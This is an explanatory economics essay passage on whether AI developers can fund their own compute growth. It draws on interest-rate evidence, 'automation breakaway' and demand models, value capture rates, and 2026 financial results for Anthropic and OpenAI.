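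In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same economists noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors can know. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same evidence, including a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent in May 2023, to argue against human-level AI within 20 years.

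Evidence from ordinary times gives some support for the link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so the yield, or yearly return, measures the real rate directly. They also used inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected more growth. But the differences in growth were only a few percentage points, so extending the result to 30 percent growth relies on theory.

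The test is also much better at detecting investors' confidence in a takeoff than their belief in a small chance of one, because a safe bond still pays if the takeoff never comes and its owner needs the money. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, everyone becomes so rich that extra money is worthless. A ten-year bond then loses a tenth of its value, which raises its yield by only about one percentage point. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield by about seven points. Low rates in 2023 were therefore strong evidence that investors did not expect a takeoff soon, but weak evidence that they ruled one out.

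### Objections to the test

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth is "not really one thing", since it can mean more of the same goods or entirely new ones. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. If AI produced, say, treatments that no one can buy today, money would stay valuable to people who were already rich. They also accept that the link would disappear if people cared only about consuming more than their neighbours, since a boom that lifted everyone equally would leave them no better off.

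Uncertainty and inequality are more serious problems. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a later paper by Maresca (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, 2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. This can happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their pay. In Maresca's 2025 paper, by contrast, competition for a share of future AI labour raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. Two reasonable models by the same economist thus give opposite directions for interest rates, so it is risky to infer much from the bond market alone.

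*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple consumption rule, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance.

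The result is reasonably solid for the weeks closest to a release and weaker over a longer period. In the stricter of the two main tests, a fall of this size would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time over the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 12 percent of the time over 30. If theta is 2, the fall would imply that each release cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider this surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

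One of these explanations matters directly for the reinvestment loop. If the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, good news about AI increases the supply of savings, which lowers interest rates and makes it cheaper to finance more compute. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That might fit the savings explanation, since the profits from closed models go to fewer people.

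### Interest rates in 2026

In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Rates have since risen a good deal. The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from real rates, not expected inflation.

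Expected growth may be one reason long-term bond yields have risen. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. According to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026), analysts at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations. They thought inflation and government deficits mattered more.

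*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise in yields to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice their total for all of 2025, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* from the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). AI companies were still a fairly small part of the demand for savings, though, since the US government was heading for a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year. If AI companies' borrowing keeps growing, it will raise the cost of financing more compute.

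A real yield of 2.9 percent is far below what the simple theory predicts for a takeoff. With a rho of 1 percent and a theta of 1, it corresponds to consumption growth of about 1.9 percent a year. The yield is also far below the 50 percent a year that new compute earns in the worked example. If companies could reliably earn that much, they would keep borrowing until interest rates rose towards it. The gap could reflect the risk of building data centres as well as modest expectations, and Maresca's later model shows that the reward for risk could become large.

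## Whether saving from wages is still needed

The saving rates so far have mostly applied to a whole economy, regardless of who earned the income. With AI labour, who earns it might matter a great deal, because AI labour moves income from workers to owners. Workers save part of their pay, and some of those savings pay for machines. If AI reduces total pay, it also reduces this source of funds, so automation could undermine its own financing.

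Edhan and Hellman study when that risk ends. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital income and AI income alone is enough to fund continued automation. People may still save from their wages after that point, but automation no longer depends on it.

### The breakaway condition

Output in the model depends on ordinary capital K, human labour L and AI labour Λ (the Greek letter lambda). AI labour performs a share β of all tasks, and people perform the rest:

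Y = K^a × M^(1−a), where M = [(1−β)hL^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

M is the combined labour of people and AI, and a is capital's share of income, as before. The term h measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily AI labour replaces people. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1−ρ), which is always above one, so a shortage of human work can't cap output in this model. This rules out the bottlenecks that Jones and others consider the main limit on growth.

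Owners of ordinary capital receive aY. The other (1−a)Y pays for labour, and a fraction q of it goes to the owners of AI labour. If people save a fraction sK of capital income and sΛ of AI income, the saving from these two sources is

[sK × a + sΛ × (1−a) × q] × Y

Breakaway occurs when this amount covers the investment that continued automation requires.

Suppose that output is 100, a is 0.4, the saving rates on capital and AI income are both 50 percent, and the required investment is 35. Saving from capital and AI is then 20 + 30q. If AI earns a fifth of labour income (q = 0.2), this saving is 26, and workers would have to save about 19 percent of their income of 48 to supply the missing 9. If AI earns four fifths of labour income, it is 44, and saving from wages is no longer needed. Breakaway comes at q = 0.5, where saving from capital and AI reaches the required 35.

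The answer depends heavily on the saving rates. If both were 30 percent, saving from capital and AI could never exceed 30 percent, and no amount of automation would cause breakaway. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate the saving rates or anything else in their model, so it can't show how close any real economy is to breakaway. They also assume, unrealistically, that owners collect the full value of what AI labour produces.

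The condition classifies income by its source, regardless of who receives it. When a teacher reinvests the dividends on her shares, that counts as saving from capital. Breakaway therefore doesn't require workers to stop financing automation, because they can still do so from their capital income.

### Reaching breakaway and staying there

The required investment has several parts. Owners must replace the capital and AI labour that wear out, keep up the tools that help people work, and pay to automate new tasks. In the paper's simplest version, each unit of spending on new automation takes over a fixed fraction c of the tasks people still do. If automation advances by a share v of all tasks each year, it costs

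v / (c × (1−β))

Each further task costs more to automate as fewer remain, because a given amount of spending automates a fixed fraction of the tasks people still do. Automating another 1 percent of all tasks costs ten times as much when people do 5 percent of them as when they do 50 percent.

The table below adds this cost to the earlier example. It assumes that human labour, counting the help people get from AI, is as plentiful as AI labour, so q equals β and output stays at 100. Upkeep costs 30 a year, and new automation costs 5 a year when AI does half the tasks.

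| Share of tasks AI does | Saving from capital and AI | Required investment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | 33.1 | −7.1 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 70% | 41 | 38.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 44 | 42.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 47 | 55 | −8 |

This economy reaches breakaway at 50 percent and loses it again at about 83 percent. Edhan and Hellman prove that, in general, for an economy to stay in breakaway, its next step must not reduce the surplus wherever the surplus is zero. If the stocks of capital and AI labour stay constant, each newly automated task must add at least as much to saving as to the bill.

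Whether the cost of automation rises sharply near the end depends on the required pace, v, which Edhan and Hellman allow to slow as fewer tasks remain. If v shrank in proportion to the remaining tasks, automation would cost 5 a year throughout, and the economy in the table would never lose breakaway after reaching it. Edhan and Hellman take the pace as given and interpret it only loosely, so their model can't be used to tell which case is more realistic. A real economy that ran short at 83 percent would probably automate the remaining tasks more slowly.

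Breakaway is also a much weaker condition than fast growth. The investment required for breakaway only keeps the stocks of capital and AI labour from shrinking while automation advances. For those stocks to grow 30 percent a year, saving would have to be much higher.

### Breakaway while output falls

Automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even when it lowers output. In the model, automating more tasks raises output only if AI labour is more plentiful than human labour, where human labour includes the help people get from AI. Otherwise, automation spreads scarce AI workers over more tasks and crowds people into fewer.

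For instance, suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2, there is about a fifth less AI labour than human labour, and the saving rates and a stay as before. If AI's share of tasks rises from 50 to 60 percent, output falls from 100 to 98.7. But AI's share of labour income rises from 47 to 57 percent, and saving from capital and AI rises from 34.2 to 36.8. If the required investment stayed at 35, saving from capital and AI would now cover it without any saving from wages.

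This result arises partly because the breakaway condition ignores the fall in workers' saving. In the example, workers save less because their total pay falls from 31.6 to 25.2. Total saving in the economy still rises as long as workers save less than about 40 percent of their pay, which most do. The example does not explain why firms would automate tasks when doing so lowers output, because the model takes the pace of automation as given.

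Buying more AI labour, as opposed to giving it more tasks, always increases the saving from capital and AI. It lowers total pay if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1/a, which is 2.5 in this example. Below 2.5, total pay rises, and both sources of saving grow.

More AI labour also costs more to maintain. If the elasticity is 2, q is 0.5 and a fifth of AI labour wears out each year, an extra dollar of AI labour pays for its upkeep only if AI labour earns at least 42 cents a year per dollar invested. Below that return, buying more of it moves the economy away from breakaway.

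### What happens to workers' saving near full automation

Total pay can shrink even if the remaining jobs pay well. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks that disappears only when AI can do all of them. If AI can do a random 90 percent of tasks, 10 percent of jobs with one core task survive, compared with 65 percent of jobs with ten. Close to full automation, each further step cuts the number of jobs and total pay in the same proportion, so average pay per surviving job need not fall. Workers' saving depends on total pay, so it could nearly disappear while a few people still earn a great deal.

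Investors might start relying less on workers' savings before that money runs out. Edhan and Hellman assume that raising money from workers carries extra costs, such as fees, and that changing the source of funds quickly is expensive. Investors who expect pay to fall then begin to shift away from workers' savings while that money is still worth more than it costs. The formal result holds only under these assumptions about costs, and the paper offers no evidence for them.

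### When lower wages starve investment

The opposing worry is that the economy never reaches breakaway. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), life has two periods. Young people do unskilled work, save a fixed share of their pay and invest it in machines and in their own skills. Old people live on the returns and save nothing, so all investment comes out of young people's wages.

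Sachs and Kotlikoff then make machines ten times as productive at unskilled work. Young workers' wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53, and their saving falls in the same proportion. The next generation starts out with fewer machines and fewer skills, which lowers its wages further, until machines, skills and wages all settle at lower levels. The people who own the machines and skills when the improvement arrives gain a great deal, but every later generation is worse off than before.

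Sachs and Kotlikoff show that more capable machines can make everyone better off if the government taxes part of the older generation's windfall and gives it to the young.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us* (2015), find a similar decline when software lasts longer. At first, programmers are in demand because their code stays useful. As old code piles up, firms need fewer programmers, and those who move into other work push down wages there. In one of their simulations, described by Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the share of old code that stays useful rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. Capital ends 65 percent lower and wages 25 percent lower.

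That simulation assumes a saving rate of 0.2. At a rate of 0.85, the same improvement in software raises long-run welfare. *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that harm is more likely when people save little. In some versions of its model, small improvements in robots hurt future generations while large ones help them. Each period in the Benzell model lasts 30 to 40 years, as Imas points out, so the decline is slow and governments would have a long time to respond.

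The argument also needs wages to fall. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), young people also save for retirement, but AI raises the overall productivity of labour, so wages rise and no shortage of saving develops. This result reverses only if AI and labour are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates describe past technology, and AI that can do whole jobs might well be a closer substitute.

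The main disagreement is over who saves. If young workers did all the saving, as Sachs and Kotlikoff assume, falling wages would severely reduce investment. But Fornaro and Wolf (2026) report in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that the richest tenth of Americans own most of the country's capital. Rich households also tend to spend a smaller fraction of their income than workers do. A severe shortage of investment therefore looks unlikely in the United States, unless most of the owners are retirees spending down their wealth.

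### Wealth, asset prices and saving

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, takes the opposite extreme. Workers spend everything they earn, so displacing them can't reduce saving. Owners value wealth for its own sake, and the richer they are, the lower the return they accept for holding still more capital. In the long run the interest rate is

rho / (1 + m × W)

where rho is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and m measures how much they care about wealth itself. If rho is 6 percent, the rate is 4 percent when m × W is 0.5 and 2 percent when it is 2.

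AI keeps the return on capital from falling for a while, because AI labour and ordinary capital grow together. Eventually a shortage of data or power, or firms' limited ability to absorb AI, brings diminishing returns back. Before then, the return that owners demand may drop below the return they earn on capital. If capital passes the level at which this happens, it keeps growing without help until the economy settles at a high level of capital, but if it stays below that level, it shrinks back to a low one.

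In the July 2026 version of the paper, an economy that starts at the low level stays there if investors price AI correctly. It can cross the threshold only if they temporarily overestimate the returns. High share prices then encourage companies to build capital, which remains after prices fall. In Caballero's January version, the high prices were rational but fragile, since they lasted only as long as investors' beliefs stayed coordinated.

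If investors lose confidence before the economy reaches the threshold, prices crash and the economy slides back to where it began. Suppose investors at first expect an extra 4 percentage points of return, then cut that to 2 points after two years of disappointing results. By the paper's learning formula, they would still expect 1 extra point after six years. Once AI is in use, each addition to the capital stock lowers the optimism needed for growth to continue.

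In this model, owners finance the investment by consuming less, and they bear the loss when share prices fall. Rising share prices make owners richer on paper but don't finance the investment, because they create no additional chips or workers. Wages never drop below their starting level, because each worker always has at least as much ordinary capital to work with as at the start, but workers' share of income falls.

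Caballero's figures are illustrative, and he doesn't fit the model to data. He considers the fall in bond yields around AI releases consistent with the model, because investors may be anticipating lower long-run interest rates. But interest rates rise in the model during the boom, so the recent increase in yields would fit too, and neither movement supports the model much.

### Who would buy the output

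A popular objection is that the loop must stop because unemployed people can't buy what AI produces. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column published by the office of Senator Sanders, raises the question of where demand for AI will come from when most people can't afford it. In an example from Imas, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent, total spending falls by nearly half, even though AI has made production much cheaper.

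The usual reply is that investment is also demand. If an owner saves a dollar and uses it to build a data centre, chip makers, builders and power companies receive it as income, just as other businesses would if a worker had spent it. Imas's example leaves investment out, while Edhan and Hellman, like Caballero, assume that all saving becomes investment. Under that assumption, spending shifts from groceries and holidays to machines, and total demand doesn't fall.

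Fornaro and Wolf compare the two outcomes in one model, where AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could raise output by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, companies invest heavily and output grows, while workers consume less at first and more later. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, weak consumer spending discourages investment, and output ends about 7 percent below where it started. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the customers that other firms lose as a result. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

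The reply is weak where it requires too much investment. When Imas adds investment to his example, it has to exceed half of all output to replace the lost consumer spending, a larger share than China invested at its peak. Without that investment, output falls from 100 to about 37.

A central bank can also encourage investment by lowering interest rates, but it can't push them much below zero, so they may not fall far enough to keep everyone employed. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the rate that keeps everyone employed rises during the early investment boom and later drops below its starting level. Automation also raises inflation at first. Keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. The central bank then has to choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment,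 which makes workers cheaper to hire and supports their incomes.

The floor on interest rates matters less if AI is very productive, since companies would then borrow even at high rates. But compute earns a high return only if someone buys what it produces, so if every company expects weak sales, none will build. An economy could avoid this by using AI mostly to make more machines, but only if its owners want ever more wealth without spending it. Caballero assumes they do, as do Fornaro and Wolf. That seems plausible for some very rich people, but much less certain for a class of owners that receives almost all of a country's income.

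Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely, because it would require nearly complete automation, owners who want nothing new and governments that do nothing. He expects weak demand to slow growth instead. He suggests that a public investment fund could pay every citizen a share of capital income, as Alaska's oil fund does for its residents. People would then have money to spend as wages fell, though they might save less of it than the current owners of capital would.

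For now, AI adds to demand. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes AI spending as strong and other parts of the American economy as weak. He thinks rising share prices, by making consumers feel richer, have supported spending more than data centres have, and he considers both sources of demand fragile.

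## How much of the value AI creates reaches its developers

In most of the models so far, the owners of AI labour receive everything it produces. A real developer sells to customers, who buy only if the AI's work is worth more to them than its price, and other companies also take a share of the value. How much the developer can reinvest depends on its capture rate, the fraction of the value created by an AI system that it receives as revenue. Value here means the most that customers would pay rather than go without the AI's work.

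### Where one dollar goes

Suppose an insurer uses an AI application to process claims, and the work is worth $1 to it. The insurer pays 36 cents to the company that sells the application, which pays 30 cents to the developer of the underlying model. The developer rents compute from a cloud provider, which buys chips.

| Who | Receives | Pays on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $1.00 of value | 36¢ to the application seller | 64¢ |
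| Application seller | 36¢ | 30¢ to the developer | 6¢ |
| Developer | 30¢ | 17¢ for compute, 8¢ for staff and other costs | 5¢ |
| Cloud provider | 17¢ | 9¢ to the chip maker | 8¢ |
| Chip maker | 9¢ | | 9¢ |

Each company's capture rate is its revenue divided by the dollar of value, which gives 36 percent for the application seller, 30 for the developer, 17 for the cloud provider and 9 for the chip maker. The rates overlap because some of the same cents count as revenue for more than one company. After running costs, the developer keeps 5 percent of the value. The split of the developer's 30 cents roughly matches the 2026 accounts of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the other figures are invented. A developer that sells directly to the insurer cuts out the application seller, and one that owns its data centres keeps the cloud provider's share but has to pay for buildings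 and replace old chips.

The share of AI's value that developers capture strongly affects how much work AI must do to pay for itself. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, puts the revenue that AI firms need to justify current spending at $2.5 trillion a year. If a job is worth $100,000 a year, that revenue would correspond to 25 million jobs if the firms keep all the value AI creates, or 250 million if they keep a tenth.

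### The company's loop formula

For a company that owns its compute, reinvests everything it earns and raises no outside money, the growth rate of its compute is

growth = m × v − e − d

Here m is the capture rate, v is the value a dollar of compute creates in a year, e is the yearly running cost per dollar of compute, and d is depreciation. The formula is like sA − d for a whole economy, except that the company can invest only what customers pay it.

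Suppose a dollar of compute yields $3 of value a year, running costs are $0.30 and depreciation is 25 percent. If the developer captures 30 percent of that value, it takes in $0.90, has $0.60 left after running costs and spends $0.25 of that on replacing worn-out chips. The remaining $0.35 can buy new compute, so the stock grows by at most 35 percent a year.

| Capture rate | Revenue per dollar of compute | Left after running costs | Growth of compute |
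|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.30 | $0.00 | −25% |
| 18.3% | $0.55 | $0.25 | 0% |
| 20% | $0.60 | $0.30 | 5% |
| 30% | $0.90 | $0.60 | 35% |
| 50% | $1.50 | $1.20 | 95% |

If the company captures 10 percent of the value, its revenue just covers its running costs. It can't replace its chips, so its stock of compute shrinks by a quarter a year, even though every dollar of compute creates $3 of value. Each additional percentage point of capture adds three points of growth, so a small error in estimating m, the share captured, greatly changes the estimated growth rate.

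The example also assumes that all of the compute serves customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that most work on explosive growth ignores the economics of running an AI company, which has to pay for training and experiments out of what it earns by selling access to finished models. It guesses, extremely roughly by its own account, that 60 percent of a developer's compute serves customers, 30 percent trains the next model and 10 percent runs experiments. With that split, revenue at a 30 percent capture rate drops from $0.90 to $0.54 per dollar of compute, and growth drops from 35 percent to −1 percent. Training increases revenue later if it keeps the company's models ahead of its rivals', but until then the loop needs a higher capture rate or money from investors to grow.

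### What innovators have kept in the past

History gives some reason to expect AI developers to capture little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) modeled the extra profits American businesses earn from innovation and concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the benefits to society. In a 2004 version covering 1948 to 2001, he put the fraction at about 2.2 percent. Innovators kept around 7 percent of the gains at first, but these profits faded by about 20 percent a year as rivals caught up, while customers continued to benefit. The title refers to an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and calculates his fortune at the old price of gold. Valuing a hundred million AI workers at today's wages is a similar mistake, because it ignores how the new supply would affect the price.

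Nordhaus's 2.2 percent counts only profits above the normal return on capital, so it is not a capture rate in the sense used here. If the normal return is 10 percent a year, a developer in the worked example facing fierce competition would charge $0.65 per dollar of compute, which covers running costs, depreciation and that return. Its capture rate would be 22 percent and its compute could grow 10 percent a year. If it also kept 2.2 percent of the remaining $2.35 of benefit, growth would be about 15 percent, and at the initial 7 percent it would be about 26 percent. Nordhaus's result therefore allows a self-financing loop, but with growth closer to that of an ordinary successful company than to a takeoff. The result is also an average over half a century of inventions, and some firms did far better.

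Estimates of what users gain from AI also suggest that developers capture little of the value, at least from consumers. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, meaning value beyond what they paid. In online experiments, they asked people to choose between keeping AI tools and being paid to give them up for a month. The average user wanted about $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year across 82 million users. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that four large developers earned from generative AI in the United States, which would put the capture rate near 7 percent.

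That figure is probably too low as a guide to 2026. People's answers about going a month without a product are noisy, and many of them used free versions. Businesses may pay much closer to what the work is worth. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in June that companies were willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for AI that writes software, and that technology companies together were paying Anthropic $3 billion to $4 billion a month. At that price, the AI costs about as much as the programmer. Unless it multiplies the programmer's output several times, the AI's developer must be capturing a good part of the value.

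### Falling prices and open-weight rivals

The price of any given level of AI ability has dropped quickly. According to Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, running a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (the chunks of text by which developers usually bill) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the cheapest models able to reach fixed scores on several tests and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

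Developers avoid most of this fall by selling newer models, for which customers pay more, so the prices they receive fall more slowly. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing down the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year. Anthropic's figures suggest a slower decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would have been about 3.5 percent higher, which corresponds to prices falling roughly 13 percent a year.

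Lower prices don't have to weaken the loop, since better software and chips also let each dollar of compute do more work. In the worked example, a 30 percent price cut with nothing else changed lowers revenue per dollar of compute from $0.90 to $0.63 and growth from 35 to 8 percent a year. A 50 percent cut shrinks the compute stock by 10 percent a year. To keep revenue constant, each dollar of compute would have to do 43 percent more work after the 30 percent cut and twice as much after the 50 percent cut, and customers would have to buy the extra work.

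Open-weight models limit how much value developers can capture because they give customers an alternative. Suppose the best closed model produces $3 of value on a given amount of compute, while an open-weight model produces $2.75 on the same compute and a cloud provider charges $0.65 to run it. The customer gains $2.10 by using the open model, so the closed model's developer can charge at most $0.90. That is the 30 percent capture rate in the worked example, and it depends on a quality gap of only about 8 percent.

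| Value from the open-weight model | Most the developer can charge | Capture rate | Growth of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | $1.25 | 42% | 70% |
| $2.75 | $0.90 | 30% | 35% |
| $3.00 | $0.65 | 22% | 10% |

If the open model catches up completely, the developer earns only the normal return. A developer therefore has to keep spending on new models to hold its capture rate steady, and the formula omits this spending unless the running costs include it.

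### Margins on running the models

A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For an AI developer, most of these costs come from inference, which means running a finished model. Evans thinks inference clearly has positive gross margins, but that the industry is still far from settling its prices and margin structure.

Published figures for Anthropic's margin differ widely. Before the company published its accounts, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. According to PitchBook, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time required gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the present annual rate. After the accounts came out, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*,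 gave a margin of 85 percent. The two figures are probably based on different costs. The higher one would make sense if it included little beyond the compute that serves paying customers.

Anthropic's total compute bill gives a rough check. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, calculates that revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. After paying the whole compute bill, including research, Anthropic had 52 percent of its revenue left in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. Sacra warns that this is not a gross margin. But since the bill includes more than the cost of serving customers, the true second-quarter gross margin was probably above PitchBook's estimate.

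### The 2026 accounts

Company accounts record what customers paid but not what the work was worth to them, so they can't be used to calculate the capture rate. They do show whether revenue covers running costs and leaves something to reinvest. Anthropic published its results in the prospectus for its November share sale. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor documents and press reports, including The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

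| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | +15% | −109% |

The adjusted results leave out pay in company shares. Anthropic's result also leaves out charges for employees' charitable donations, $2 billion of which came from a donation-matching programme.

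Anthropic comes close to financing itself. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. It had grown to its present size on about $10 billion of investors' money, which was possible only because other companies built most of the data centres and rented them out. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, so $6.6 billion would pay for about a sixth of one.

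Based on Sacra's ratios, Anthropic's compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion in the third quarter and its revenue by about $5.4 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter. Part of the reason is that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year deals. If long-term contracts had supplied the same compute for 25 percent less, its adjusted margin would have been about 22 percent, above the second quarter's 19 percent. Compute bought in September may also not bring in customers until later, so one quarter is weak evidence of falling returns.

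Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its earnings. Nolan puts them at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside that total. These are future running costs more than investments out of profit, so they should be compared with revenue. If the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over ten years and compute still took 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $154 billion of revenue a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. A company growing 47 percent a quarter could plausibly reach that target, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. Oracle, which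 builds data centres for AI companies, has also made commitments that outlast its customers' contracts. Fortune reports that it has signed $248 billion of leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while those contracts often last five.

OpenAI is a long way from financing itself. In the third quarter it spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, though its loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion. Its annualised revenue was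 about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target.

Many of OpenAI's users pay nothing, which lowers the share of value it captures. It began showing them advertisements in February 2026. By August, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore 2026), advertising was on track to earn $1 billion a year, only about 2 percent of revenue.

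The worked example looks optimistic compared with OpenAI's numbers. It assumes 90 cents of revenue a year for each dollar of compute, whereas OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt in 2025 comes to roughly 25 cents if a gigawatt costs $41 billion. With depreciation of 25 percent, that would only cover replacing old chips, with nothing left for electricity. Some of OpenAI's compute was training future models, and a company growing this fast always has new capacity that customers aren't using yet. But even twice the revenue per dollar of compute would fall short of the 55 cents needed to break even in the example.

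### When a whole economy can ignore capture

Economy-wide models such as Y = AK contain no capture rate, and for many purposes they don't require one, because Y counts all output, whoever receives it. Value that the developer doesn't capture goes to customers, who can save part of it and lend it to developers or buy their shares. In the worked example, customers keep $2.10 for each dollar of compute when the capture rate is 30 percent. If they save a fifth of that and put it all into compute, they add 42 cents to the 60 cents that the developer invests. After depreciation, compute then grows 77 percent a year instead of 35 percent. Much of the $141 billion that Anthropic raised came in a similar way, from investors putting income from other businesses into AI.

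The argument fails if developers capture too little of the value for investment in compute to be profitable. With a capture rate of 10 percent, customers keep $2.70 and save a fifth of that, or 54 cents, which would be enough to grow the stock of compute by 29 percent a year if it were invested there. But anyone who bought a dollar of compute would earn nothing after running costs and lose 25 cents to depreciation. The savings would go into houses or government bonds instead, although each dollar of compute creates $2.45 of value a year after all costs. A government could make compute profitable by taxing some of the gains and subsidising it. Without such a policy, models that ignore capture overstate investment in AI, and the error grows with the gap between the value of compute and what its owner earns.

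It also fails to the extent that the value never becomes money. A business that saves $100 on accounting can invest that $100, but someone who would want $98 to give up a chatbot for a month doesn't have an extra $98. Most of the consumer surplus that Collis and Brynjolfsson measured is probably of this second kind. It makes people better off, but it can pay for chips only if it leads them to spend less on something else.

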